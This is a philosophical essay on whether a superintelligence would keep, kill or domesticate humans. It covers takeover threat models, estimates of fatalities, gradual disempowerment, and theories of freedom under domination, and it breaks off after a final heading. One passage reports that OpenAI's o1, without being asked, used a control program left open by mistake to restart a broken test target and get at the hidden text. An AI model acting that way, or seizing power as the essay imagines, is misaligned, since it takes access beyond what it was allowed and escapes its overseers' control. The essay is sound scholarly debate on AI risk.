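A large gap in intelligence is weak evidence that the smarter species would keep the other as pets. People are further above ants than above dogs, yet hardly anyone keeps ants. Both comparisons came up at the Singularity Summit covered in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). Yudkowsky explained Vinge's view there by saying that humans would be to a superhuman mind as ants are to us. If that comparison is right, it gives us no reason to expect that such a mind would keep humans as pets.

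People treat animals of similar intelligence very differently, so the gap between human and animal minds doesn't by itself determine which animals become pets. Wolves are about as clever as dogs, but very few people live with one. Pigs do well on many of the same tests as dogs, and farmers slaughter more than a billion of them a year. Even among dogs, the majority by most estimates roam freely around villages and rubbish dumps without an owner who confines them, though the gap between them and people is the same as for household dogs.

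A gap isn't necessary either. Hudson was as intelligent as the courtiers who laughed at him, and understood them well enough to take offence.

Pets can also understand a good deal about much cleverer keepers. In 2002 the anthropologist Brian Hare and his colleagues compared dogs and chimpanzees. An experimenter hid food under one of two containers and then pointed at, looked at or tapped the right one. Dogs used these hints more reliably than chimpanzees did, and even puppies raised with little human contact did well. In an experiment published in 2003 by Josep Call and his colleagues, a person forbade dogs to take food, and the dogs took more when the person's eyes were closed than when they were open. A dog that sees you pick up the car keys can predict a journey, though it may not know whether you are going to the park or the vet, and it doesn't know what a vaccination is for.

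Humans could be in a similar position with a superintelligence. They would probably understand it better than dogs understand people, because they can ask questions and write down the answers. But like a prisoner who understands his jailers, they might still be unable to change the conditions they live under.

The argument that a gap between human and superintelligent minds would make humans pets needs three more premises. One is that superintelligences would have far more power than humans over the conditions of human life. Nielsen doubted that great intelligence brings such power, and a brilliant machine that could only answer questions about chess would not have it. Superintelligences might also gain power without a struggle. A speaker at the 2007 summit imagined giving everyone an AI assistant to guide their moral choices, and Bailey wondered whether he could really ignore the suggestions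 of something so much smarter than him. If he always followed them, the assistant would be making his decisions even though he was still formally in charge.

Another premise is that humans would depend on these minds, but not vice versa. Humans can come to depend even on quite stupid machines. In 1970, Darrach listed the power grid, the airlines and food distribution among the systems that would break down if someone disconnected their computers. The premise that the minds would not depend on humans rules out Butler's future and one of Wozniak's two reasons for optimism. If the machines needed us, we could threaten to stop working, which would give us some say over the terms as long as they couldn't force us to continue.

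The remaining premise is that the minds would be attached to humans or enjoy having them around. Without it, humans might be livestock, wildlife or in the way. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that superintelligences will have power over humans and, if they do, 80 per cent sure that humans will depend on them but they won't depend on humans. If she then gives only a 10 per cent chance that such minds would want human company, she should put the chance of humans becoming pets at about 7 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone can be nearly certain about the power of superintelligence and still think pets unlikely. Most of the disagreement is about attachment, and the size of the gap between humans and such minds is almost no evidence about that. People have complete power over the hens that lay their eggs, for example, but few want the hens' company.

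## Whether a superintelligence would keep humans at all

A superintelligence could have complete power over humans and no wish for their company. Some people think humans would still survive, because sparing them would take almost none of its resources or because law would protect them. Others hope that machines will be slightly kind by accident, or that engineers can make them kind on purpose. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that none of this would save us from a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, summarizes one of their reasons as "We won't make the best pets". If something about humans pleased a superintelligence, it could design a creature that pleased it more.

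### The price of Earth's sunlight

A superintelligence that wanted a lot of energy might surround the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Earth would then freeze unless the shell had a gap in the right place. The gap could be very small. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius d is about 150 million km, and Earth catches only what falls on a disc whose radius r is about 6,370 km. Earth's share is

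πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, since it would hardly notice the loss.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts that Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light, but not that a superintelligence would therefore leave us that light. The luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion. The same share of his fortune is $77, and he doesn't send $77 to every stranger who would like it, though he could. Yudkowsky argues that whether someone gives depends almost entirely on whether they want to, and very little on how rich they are. If Arnault gave $77 to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far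 more possible causes than that.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because Earth already has its sunlight. A superintelligence that took it would be more like a rich person robbing a stranger of $77 than one refusing to give $77 away. The law, habit and some regard for other people keep most rich people from doing that, but might not restrain a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky adds that a machine that wanted humans around wouldn't need a big solar system to keep them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the machine may also want the Sun's mass. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with its mass. A superintelligence that took the Sun apart for material would have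 to light Earth some other way. That would still take few of its resources, but it would have to make some effort for us.

### What an indifferent machine would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considers a machine that is indifferent to humans. It could take the usable energy in plants and animals as well as the Sun's, as long as it gained more energy from living things than it spent harvesting them. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and killing them could be easier than watching them.

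Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. The main drawback of sparing them would be delay. Building factories as fast as possible would ruin the climate, and keeping Earth livable might delay the AI by about a month. Another commenter answered the worry about rivals by observing that even several superintelligent guards for each human would take very few resources.

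If sparing humans would take so few resources, a tiny preference for human survival could be enough. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano noted that people spend far more than that on many things, including the environment and strangers they mostly don't care about. He still thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, most likely because of war between AI systems. In such a war, an AI that delayed for a few days to spare humans could lose, whereas the delay would hardly matter if it had no competitors.

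Soares and Christiano therefore more or less agree that a powerful machine would kill us if it were wholly indifferent to us, but they disagree about whether it would be.

### Kindness by accident

Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of caring would be enough, but he doesn't think it would be easier to produce than a large amount. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compared it to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time and an old operating system for the rest, since programmers would still have to write all of Windows 11.

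That is a good argument about kindness that engineers have to design, but Christiano was thinking of kindness that arises without design. Humans evolved without anyone designing them to be kind to other species, yet many people care a little whether a cow gets what it wants. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weaker beings. Humans are the only minds of this sort that anyone has observed, so he found it odd to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind.

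Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents of human history that might explain our kindness. For example, our ancestors lived among relatives, needed to trade favours, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. He concluded that a machine with a different history would very probably lack kindness. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that if ten unrelated things each made humans a bit kinder, then kindness has many possible sources, and other minds would probably have some of their own. Language models learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and companies then reward them for being kind to users.

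Christiano found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever and then more or less stopped, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer. If kindness lowered the AI's scores on its tasks, enough training would remove it. Whether that happens depends on the tasks. An AI trained to run a company against ruthless competitors would be under more pressure to lose its kindness than one trained to teach children to read.

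### Wolves and dogs

Soares doubts that a superintelligence would preserve humans as they are, even if it cared about them a little. He said in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that people once had useful relationships with wolves and cared about them a bit, but cared slightly more about something that wasn't quite a wolf, so they bred dogs. A superintelligence with some fondness for humans might likewise alter them to suit its other preferences.

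*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a hypothetical AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, so humanity would end the first time somebody wished for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They think even a future where some happy humans live in a terrarium is a narrow and unlikely outcome.

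Christiano answered that kindness usually involves paying attention to how the other party reacts. If you try to help some creatures and they hate it, you try something else. You don't need a complete theory of their welfare to notice that they don't want to die. Soares replied that the danger was subtler, because people might agree to every step and still end up in a situation they would have refused at the outset. For example, you might let a machine make you worry less, then need less company, then enjoy smaller rooms, and end up content to live in a tiny one.

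It seems worth distinguishing survival from staying as we are. Christiano's point is strong against the claim that a slightly kind machine would kill everyone by mistake, since a wish to stay alive is about the easiest human preference to detect. It is weaker against the claim that such a machine would slowly alter people, because each change also alters the person whose consent the machine seeks. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a machine to keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

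The breeding of dogs is also a mixed precedent. Wolves still exist, though dogs outnumber them by more than a thousand to one. The change from wolf to dog took thousands of years of breeding, so no individual wolf went through it. A superintelligence could presumably change humans much faster, including people already alive. If it did, it might well have pets, but they might differ from us as much as pugs differ from wolves.

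### Putting numbers on survival

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if AI systems that had gone badly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of the people then living would die, and there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He described the work as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

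He considered three ways in which people might die:

- Industrial growth might destroy the conditions people need. He put the chance of extinction from this at 15 per cent.
- The machines might kill people to gain power or keep it. If growth had not already caused extinction, he thought this would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.
- The machines might actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounted to killing them. He gave this a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

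The estimate for industrial growth rests on two guesses. Greenblatt thought it 85 per cent likely that the machines would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and 80 per cent likely that a small motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives 68 per cent. A small motive might not be enough if the machines were in a great hurry or racing one another. They might also never act on it, since most organizations are bad at carrying out priorities that matter to them a billionth as much as their main business, and an AI might be too.

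A reader who shared much of Greenblatt's reasoning put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Changing 85 per cent to 12.5 in the same multiplication lowers the result from 68 per cent to 10. This one guess about what AI systems would care about can account for nearly all of the difference between a hopeful forecast and a bleak one.

Some of the difference is only about how people define death, though. Greenblatt counts it as death if a machine turns you into an extremely different person without your informed consent, but not if you agree to have your brain copied into a computer. Soares thinks most people he meets would regard the destruction of their bodies as death, whatever happened to the copy. So two people who expect the same events could give very different figures for how many humans survive.

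### Rules that would cover weaker beings

Good, who thought the first ultraintelligent machine might be docile, also proposed a rule for dealing with beings of unequal power. Vinge calls it the Meta-Golden Rule and paraphrases it in his 1993 essay as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found the idea wonderful, but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it and that the benefit of following it was hard to explain.

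People benefit from following the ordinary golden rule because they meet again. If you help your neighbour, she may help you next week. Humans could do little for a superintelligence in return, so its reward for kindness would have to come from something stronger. This incentive would fail if everyone knew which mind was the strongest. That mind would have no selfish reason to be kind, because no stronger mind could reward it. The second strongest would then have no reason to expect kindness from the strongest, so it would have no selfish reason to be kind either, and the same would hold for each weaker mind, down to us.

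However, perhaps no mind can tell whether it is the strongest. A superintelligence might one day meet aliens who had a head start of a million years. Christiano suggested that it might also be inside a simulation, where another civilization was testing how it treats the weak and would reward it for behaving well. Even a small chance of this could matter if sparing humans takes few resources. Suppose it takes a billionth of the machine's resources, and the machine sees a one in a million chance that doing so will increase its resources by 1 per cent. The expected gain is 10^−6 × 10^−2 = 10^−8 of its resources, ten times the amount used to spare humans.

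This calculation is weak because the machine can also imagine other observers, including one that might reward efficiency and punish waste. To follow the Meta-Golden Rule out of self-interest, it would need some reason to think that powerful strangers usually reward kindness. Soares finds this kind of reasoning implausible. He does take seriously the possibility that a machine would store records of human brains and sell them to aliens. Humans would then be goods for sale, though a buyer might keep them in a zoo.

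### Trade and property

Trade might give a superintelligence a more ordinary reason to leave humans alone. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky works through an example in which each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
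|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

The result shows that trading is better than ignoring each other, but not that it is better than conquest. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land and produce more on it than the Sylvanians would ever sell, it would do better by taking the land. Horses lost their jobs when cars arrived because their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. Similarly, a superintelligence would gain more from trade than from conquest only if it valued what humans made with their land and sunlight more than what it could make there itself, which is hard to believe.

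Hanson argued in 2009 that humans could live comfortably on their property, even with nothing to sell, if machines used one body of law to keep the peace among themselves and with us. He compared choosing what kind of machines to live with to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree needs low prices and protection from theft, but she doesn't need the locals to share her values or want her work. Humans living this way would not be pets, since they would have rights against their richer neighbours.

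Humans could live well on a small share of a huge economy. If they kept only a thousandth of an economy that had grown a millionfold, they would still be a thousand times richer in total than they are now. Machines that owned property might also have a selfish reason to respect human property, because each might fear being next if the others got used to taking from the weak.

That fear protects humans only if the machines see them as members of the same group. European settlers in the Americas had elaborate property law among themselves, yet they took the land of the people already there without feeling that their own farms were at risk. Animals live among human property owners and own nothing. Humans could also lose their property legally. A superhuman salesman could persuade people to sell their land in fair and voluntary deals, leaving their heirs with nothing to retire on. Hanson's proposal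 looks most useful early on, while humans are still strong enough to help write the law and machines are still getting used to obeying it.

### Building machines that care

Hinton had given up on keeping smarter machines submissive, and proposed making them want to look after us instead. *On Geoffrey Hinton, Donna Haraway's Dog, and the Future of AI* (Piotrowska, 2025) quotes him telling the Las Vegas conference that people might be able to give machines "something like a maternal instinct", and that otherwise "we're toast".

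Hinton's critics mostly objected to the mother-and-baby relationship he had in mind. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher who spoke at the same conference, thought it was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, was more sympathetic. He said Hinton's idea resembled his own plan to build machines that can act only on objectives people give them, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to humans. But a mother can't submit to her baby, because she often has to overrule it to keep it alive.

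A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to install such an instinct. Soares accepts that a machine would not kill humans if it cared about them and enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make out of them, but he thinks people are not on course to build one. Instincts are also easy to fool. A reed warbler feeds whatever gapes in its nest, so it will raise a cuckoo chick that has pushed out the warbler's own eggs. If training gave a machine an urge to respond to crying, smiling or thanks, the machine might find something other than humans that supplied more of them.

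The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) proposes designing machines that are humble, cautious and "multilateral", which means roughly that they act together with others rather than on their own judgement alone. A machine that doubted itself would have a reason to avoid anything it couldn't undo, especially killing the last humans. This looks easier to specify than maternal love, and it doesn't require the machine to be fond of anyone.

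Yudkowsky argues that such restraint would be hard to preserve, because companies train AI to solve hard problems, and that takes persistence. In 2024, OpenAI tested whether its model o1 could break into a computer and retrieve hidden text, but the target computer had failed to start. Although nobody had asked it to repair the test, the model searched the network, found a control program that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the text. A company could train a model to give up sooner, but its customers might prefer a more persistent one. Yudkowsky also warns that a lazy machine might build a hardworking one to do its work.

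The o1 case is good evidence of persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want ever more energy after finishing it. Once o1 had the text, it stopped. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that machines with strange motives might still turn down chances to take power over humans. But he thinks relying on this would be extremely dangerous, and that if people have to do so with early systems, they should quickly move to a safer arrangement.

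### Which disagreements are about motives

Both sides accept the sunlight calculation and Ricardo's arithmetic, which no fact about AI would change. Whether drastic alteration counts as death is a question about what people value. Most of the other disagreements are about whether AI systems trained in a certain way would care about humans at all, whether that care would be for humans as they are, and whether it would last as the systems became more capable. These are factual questions, and experiments on today's models provide some evidence about them.

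The two sides interpret the existing evidence differently. In his Clearer Thinking interview, Soares gave no weight to the usual helpfulness of AI systems, because a machine that really cares about people and one with strange drives that happen to fit its training would both seem helpful today. Early humans, he said, would have seemed to care about having as many descendants as possible, and would have got better at it as they got smarter, yet their descendants invented birth control. He therefore looks to the odd cases, such as models that encouraged users' delusions even though they could answer, when asked, that this was wrong.

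He is right that helpfulness in familiar situations does little to distinguish the two theories. But if odd cases are evidence for strange drives, a decline in such cases must be some evidence against those drives, unless the models have merely got better at hiding them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have an interest in the matter because they run a company that works on automating jobs, and they say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Still, their complaint has some merit. The analogy with evolution shows that training can produce a mind that wants something other than what it was selected for, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

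### The route on which nobody decides

All these arguments imagine a superintelligence that at some point decides what to do with us. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe how people could lose control without any such decision, and without any AI that wanted to harm them or seize power. The process runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
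2. AI becomes better and cheaper at these roles, and each firm or government that uses it gains an advantage over those that don't.
3. As institutions stop needing people, a strike or a refusal to pay tax loses its force.
4. Votes and laws remain, but the institutions that are supposed to obey them have less to lose by ignoring them, and more money and skill with which to change them.
5. The losses reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying, for instance, and a government that lives on that company's taxes has little reason to refuse it.

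Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent. A government that gets most of its income from oil does not depend on a productive, educated population, and many such governments have been unresponsive to their people. But they still need people to guard the wells. If machines could do that too, such a government would depend on its citizens for almost nothing.

*The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, raises a similar worry. It argues that helpful collaboration with AI could turn into dependency and domestication, and that this is far more likely than annihilation. It compares the process to how humans turned fierce wolves into loyal companions. The comparison may be too cheerful, because people had uses for dogs and grew fond of them, while in Kulveit's scenario nobody need be fond of us. People might live on payments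 required by law, in cities whose land and electricity would be worth more if used for data centres, and their survival would depend on that law staying in force.

One objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them. A person could ask her assistant whether a new policy would leave her powerless, and millions of people with such advice might organize to stop it. That seems to be a real safeguard, which earlier groups who lost their economic value did not have. It might fail under competition, since a country that followed the advice and slowed down could fall behind one that ignored it. The safeguard would then depend on agreements between countries, and people would have to make those agreements while governments and companies still needed people.

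## Whether life as a well-kept pet would be bad

Suppose that people did come to depend on a superintelligence and that it treated them very well. Nobody was ill, hungry or frightened, and everyone could live more or less as they liked. Wozniak found such a future comforting. Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster, even if the machine's kindness never failed. His argument runs like this:

1. People should want to be free.
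2. People are not free if something dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere in people's choices as it pleases dominates them, whether or not it ever does so.
4. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices as it pleased, however friendly it was.
5. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly despite the small chance of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was that hijackers would release them after a few terrible days, they could decide to stay at home without knowing the odds. Similarly, if life as a pet is bad and is also the best that people can expect from superintelligence, they can decide against building it without working out how likely that life is. This assumes, as Luck notes, that the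 alternatives are no worse.

### The slave with a kindly master

Steps 2 and 3 rest on a theory of freedom with Roman roots. Its best-known defender, Pettit, points out in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) that the Romans considered a slave unfree even if his master was kind. The slave might do what he wanted nearly all the time, but only because his master let him.

Domination, in this theory, means being subject to another's power to interfere in your choices without your own control, whether or not the other uses that power. It has three conditions:

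- The other party can interfere, which includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading you about it.
- The power is arbitrary, which means that you have no control over how the other party uses it. Arbitrary interference may be quite sensible.
- The power affects choices that you could otherwise make yourself.

An employer who could sack you for your political opinions, but never would, meets all three. So did the British Parliament in 1766, when it repealed a hated tax on the American colonies but claimed the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit gives this as an example of a master who acts kindly but is still a master.

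The main rival theory defines freedom as the absence of interference. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free person's options to open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them. Both men reject the idea that you are free if you can do whatever you happen to want, because a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. A superintelligence might be very good at making its human pets content, but on both views it would not free them by altering them to enjoy living in tiny rooms.

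Pettit also has a rough test, the eyeball test, of whether people have enough protection from one another. Free people can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power or defer to it. Sparrow thinks nobody could do this with a superintelligence. He expects people to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please their owners, and says that many women and employees already know what it is like to keep guessing what a powerful person wants.

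However, the test is whether people have good reason to defer, not whether they do. If everyone knew that a machine was immune to flattery and never took offence, nobody would gain anything by deferring to it. People might then pass the test in practice while still having no control over the machine. Sparrow could correctly reply that they would survive only because the machine allowed them to, but this reply relies on the definition of domination, and the test adds no support for it.

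### A keeper that could never want to harm anyone

Democratic governments routinely interfere in people's lives, through taxes and speed limits for example, and Sparrow does not think this makes citizens slaves. Citizens can challenge a decision, and the government has to justify itself in terms they accept. If it fails to convince them, they can stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. *Digital Domination* (2025) calls this ability to exert power over whoever governs you "antipower".

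A friendly superintelligence might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but people would have no way to make the superintelligence keep consulting them, so it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one.

Some researchers hope for a guarantee that the machine will never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes the theory to its limits. He thinks people would still be dominated, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with fixed desires would count as an agent. If its idea of human interests was slightly wrong, making its motives unchangeable would also make the mistake permanent.

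The doubt about agency seems weak. As Luck points out, you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent. The worry about permanent mistakes is more serious, and it suggests that even Sparrow's stricter condition would not be enough. If engineers permanently fixed a machine's values in 2035, they would have had some control over it, but their great-grandchildren would have none and would live under something like a constitution that nobody could amend. Even if the machine were unable to wish them harm, they would lack the control over its power that Pettit's definition requires.

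### Whether unused power takes away freedom

Some philosophers think Pettit has misdescribed the slave with a kindly master. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, reports that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the slave is less free because his master would probably interfere if he stopped being submissive. On this view, someone whose keeper had a one in a billion chance of ever interfering would be almost perfectly free. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, agrees that a higher probability of interference is more worrying, but says it is a separate reason for concern that somebody has the power to interfere at all.

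Goldwater defends the rival theory differently. He argues that slavery interferes with a slave even when the master does nothing, just as prison walls interfere with a prisoner who never touches them. A friendly superintelligence would probably forbid people to build a dangerous rival to it. By Goldwater's reasoning, the ban would interfere with everyone, including people who had never thought of building one. He also holds that a law can protect more freedom than it takes away, so the ban might leave people freer overall. People already accept bans on building nuclear weapons without feeling like pets, but they can vote out the governments that enforce those bans. Pettit's theory explains this difference more easily than Goldwater's does.

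A more serious objection is that everybody is always dominated. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that citizens need enough power to resist their government, but that together they could also use that power to dominate any one of them. If so, domination by a superintelligence would be nothing new. Pettit answers that an existing agent who can interfere with you is different from the possibility that such an agent might form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of students who could drive their professor out of the classroom if they all decided to. Normally none of them expects the others to join in, so they don't dominate the professor.

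This answer may rescue Pettit's theory, but it gives no reason to worry less about a superintelligence, which would already be a single agent, would know its own strength, and would not need anyone to join in.

### The same argument about God

Luck replaces the superintelligence in the argument with God. God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could prevent it, so by the same reasoning people should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who would like there to be a God, even without believing in one, must reject at least one premise. Luck adds that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends.

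Luck's God need only have at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly machine. He considers whether anything about God would block the argument:

- God is good, and would interfere only for good reasons. But Sparrow has already said that benevolence doesn't stop a dictator from being one.
- God might consider people's wishes before, for example, flooding the world. But people could not remove a God who ignored them.
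- God cannot want to do wrong. Believers don't usually think this stops God from being an agent, so fixed motives need not stop a machine from being one either.
- People could not look God in the eye as an equal, so God fails the eyeball test too.

The parallel seems to hold, but it challenges only people who want God to exist. Nagel, for example, has written that he hopes there is no God. God and a machine would also differ in goodness, since God, as Luck describes him, is perfectly good by definition, while a machine would be only as good as its builders made it. Someone might welcome a master who could not go wrong and still refuse to build one that could. Luck partly agrees, since he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

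### How much freedom to want

Luck himself responds by changing the first premise. He imagines two futures in which people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves and slowly become decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten it. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against human interests and stops the attack.

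He concludes that people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while still allowing a good agent to overrule them when that is right. Such an agent would have to count the loss of freedom as a harm. It should not stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but it should stop the parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

The second future is clearly better, though mainly for the aliens. Pettit could agree that someone should prevent the attack, because he thinks one person's basic liberties must be compatible with everyone else's. A power that answered to everyone it affected, including the aliens, could prevent the attack without being anybody's master, so Luck needs a case where people should accept a master over their own affairs.

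Luck comes closer with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument about parents. Parents dominate their children, and Gheaus thinks that removing this power entirely would deprive children of good care and intimacy with their parents. She therefore wants parents to dominate their children as little as they can. Luck does not claim that adults are vulnerable in the way children are, but a superintelligence might not see much difference.

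### Five hundred comfortable years

The best case for being a pet is that, although pets are not free, a good keeper could give people something worth more than freedom. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them after a long illness. Suppose a keeper offered everyone 500 healthy years in which they could live anywhere, study anything and see their friends whenever they liked. They would give up little control in return. In a country with 50 million voters, a woman has very little control over her government and none over whether cancer kills her mother. By Berlin's standard, she might even become freer under the keeper, because she would have many more options.

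Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". Five hundred years of healthy life may meet that standard. Pettit also grants that people may hold values other than non-domination, and his theory does not measure its worth in years of life.

But control also protects people in case their keeper turns cruel, and they need that protection more the longer they expect to live. If a keeper had a 1 per cent chance each year of turning cruel, the chance that it stayed kind for 500 years would be 0.99^500, which is less than 1 per cent. Even if the yearly chance were one in ten thousand, about one in twenty people who lived with such a keeper for 500 years would see it turn cruel.

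A thought experiment can test whether control matters for any other reason. Two women, Ruth and Leila, have separate keepers and live identical lives for 500 years, with the same friendships, work and pleasures. Ruth's keeper would have to stop if she objected to something, while Leila's would decide for itself whether to stop. Neither woman ever objects or wonders what would happen if she did.

If a life is only as good as it feels from the inside, these two lives are equally good. Pettit would say that Leila was dominated and Ruth was not, since you can be dominated without knowing it. This seems right about their freedom. Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with a friend he has longed to see, and locked in. He wakes and stays gladly, but he is not free to leave. It is harder to believe that Leila's life went much worse for her. She would probably have been foolish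 to swap places with Ruth if it meant living a century less.

So control may add little to a life in which nothing goes wrong. But people choosing a keeper at the start couldn't know that nothing would go wrong, so they would all have a good reason to choose Ruth's keeper.

Perhaps people hate having a master mainly because it means ranking beneath someone. According to Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny holds a view like this. Kolodny thinks that one person is subordinate to another only if they are aware of the difference in power, and that only individual human beings can rank above you. Leila would then have no complaint, and a machine might not be the kind of thing that could be anyone's superior. Pettit replies that people under a master complain mainly about being at his mercy, and only secondarily about their rank. Pettit's view seems more plausible than Kolodny's for a keeper that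 controls the food supply.

### Purpose without need

A kept life might also be pointless. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which machines do everything useful better than people can. People would lose paid work, and they would also have no practical need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads. A machine might even look after children better than their parents did.

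Bostrom thinks people could still have purposes, partly by inventing them. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she has chosen the goal of getting it there with her own shots, so a machine can't do it for her. Other purposes come from what people want from one another. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer wouldn't give her what she wants.

This is a fairly good answer to boredom, though some people may find golf a poor replacement for curing a disease. But boredom is a separate problem from being a pet. People who had merged with machines and controlled everything would have just as little they needed to do. A well-kept human might be busy and happy playing golf, but her keeper could still close the course at any time.

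Whether life as a pet would be bad depends largely on how many decisions the keeper leaves to people. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes "happy slaves" who let a machine choose their dinner, their job, whom to date and how to vote. It argues that such people could no longer set goals for themselves and that their lives would lose any coherent meaning. A golfer who chose golf herself is in a much better position than one whose machine signed her up because it knew she would enjoy it. The case that being kept would be good for people is therefore strongest if the keeper lets them run their own lives, even badly.

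### What people owe to real pets

Philosophers disagree about whether even well-treated animals should be pets. The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks people should look after the domestic animals that already exist but breed no more of them. The law treats pets as property, so an owner can have a healthy dog put down. Francione would still object if the law changed, because he thinks breeding has made these animals permanently dependent on humans and vulnerable to them, and that kind treatment does not put this right. He and his colleague Anna Charlton live with rescued dogs and love them, but have said they would not let the last two dogs in the world breed.

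This view seems to imply that people should stop having children if those children would be a superintelligence's pets. That is hard to accept if the children would have long and happy lives. Francione could reply that children who are never born lose nothing, just as no particular dog loses anything when people stop breeding dogs. But humanity would end, and most people would probably think that worse than being dependent.

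Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, in *Zoopolis* (2011), argue that domestic animals should become citizens instead. They say that everyone is dependent at some time and that dependence need not be degrading. People with severe learning disabilities can take part in decisions with the help of someone who knows them well enough to understand what they want. Dogs also show what they like and whom they trust, and people could use this to represent them. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare Francione's solution to ending slavery by ensuring that slaves had no descendants. They think the right remedy is to give the victims full membership in society.

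Humans would be much easier to represent than dogs because they can say what they want. A superintelligence that gave humans citizenship could let them live where they liked, have children and take part in its decisions. But a dog's citizenship would protect it from a bad owner only if other humans enforced the law, and dogs could do nothing if humans as a whole decided to stop. People under several superintelligences might likewise be safe from any one of them only as long as the others protected them.

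### When people cannot follow the keeper's reasons

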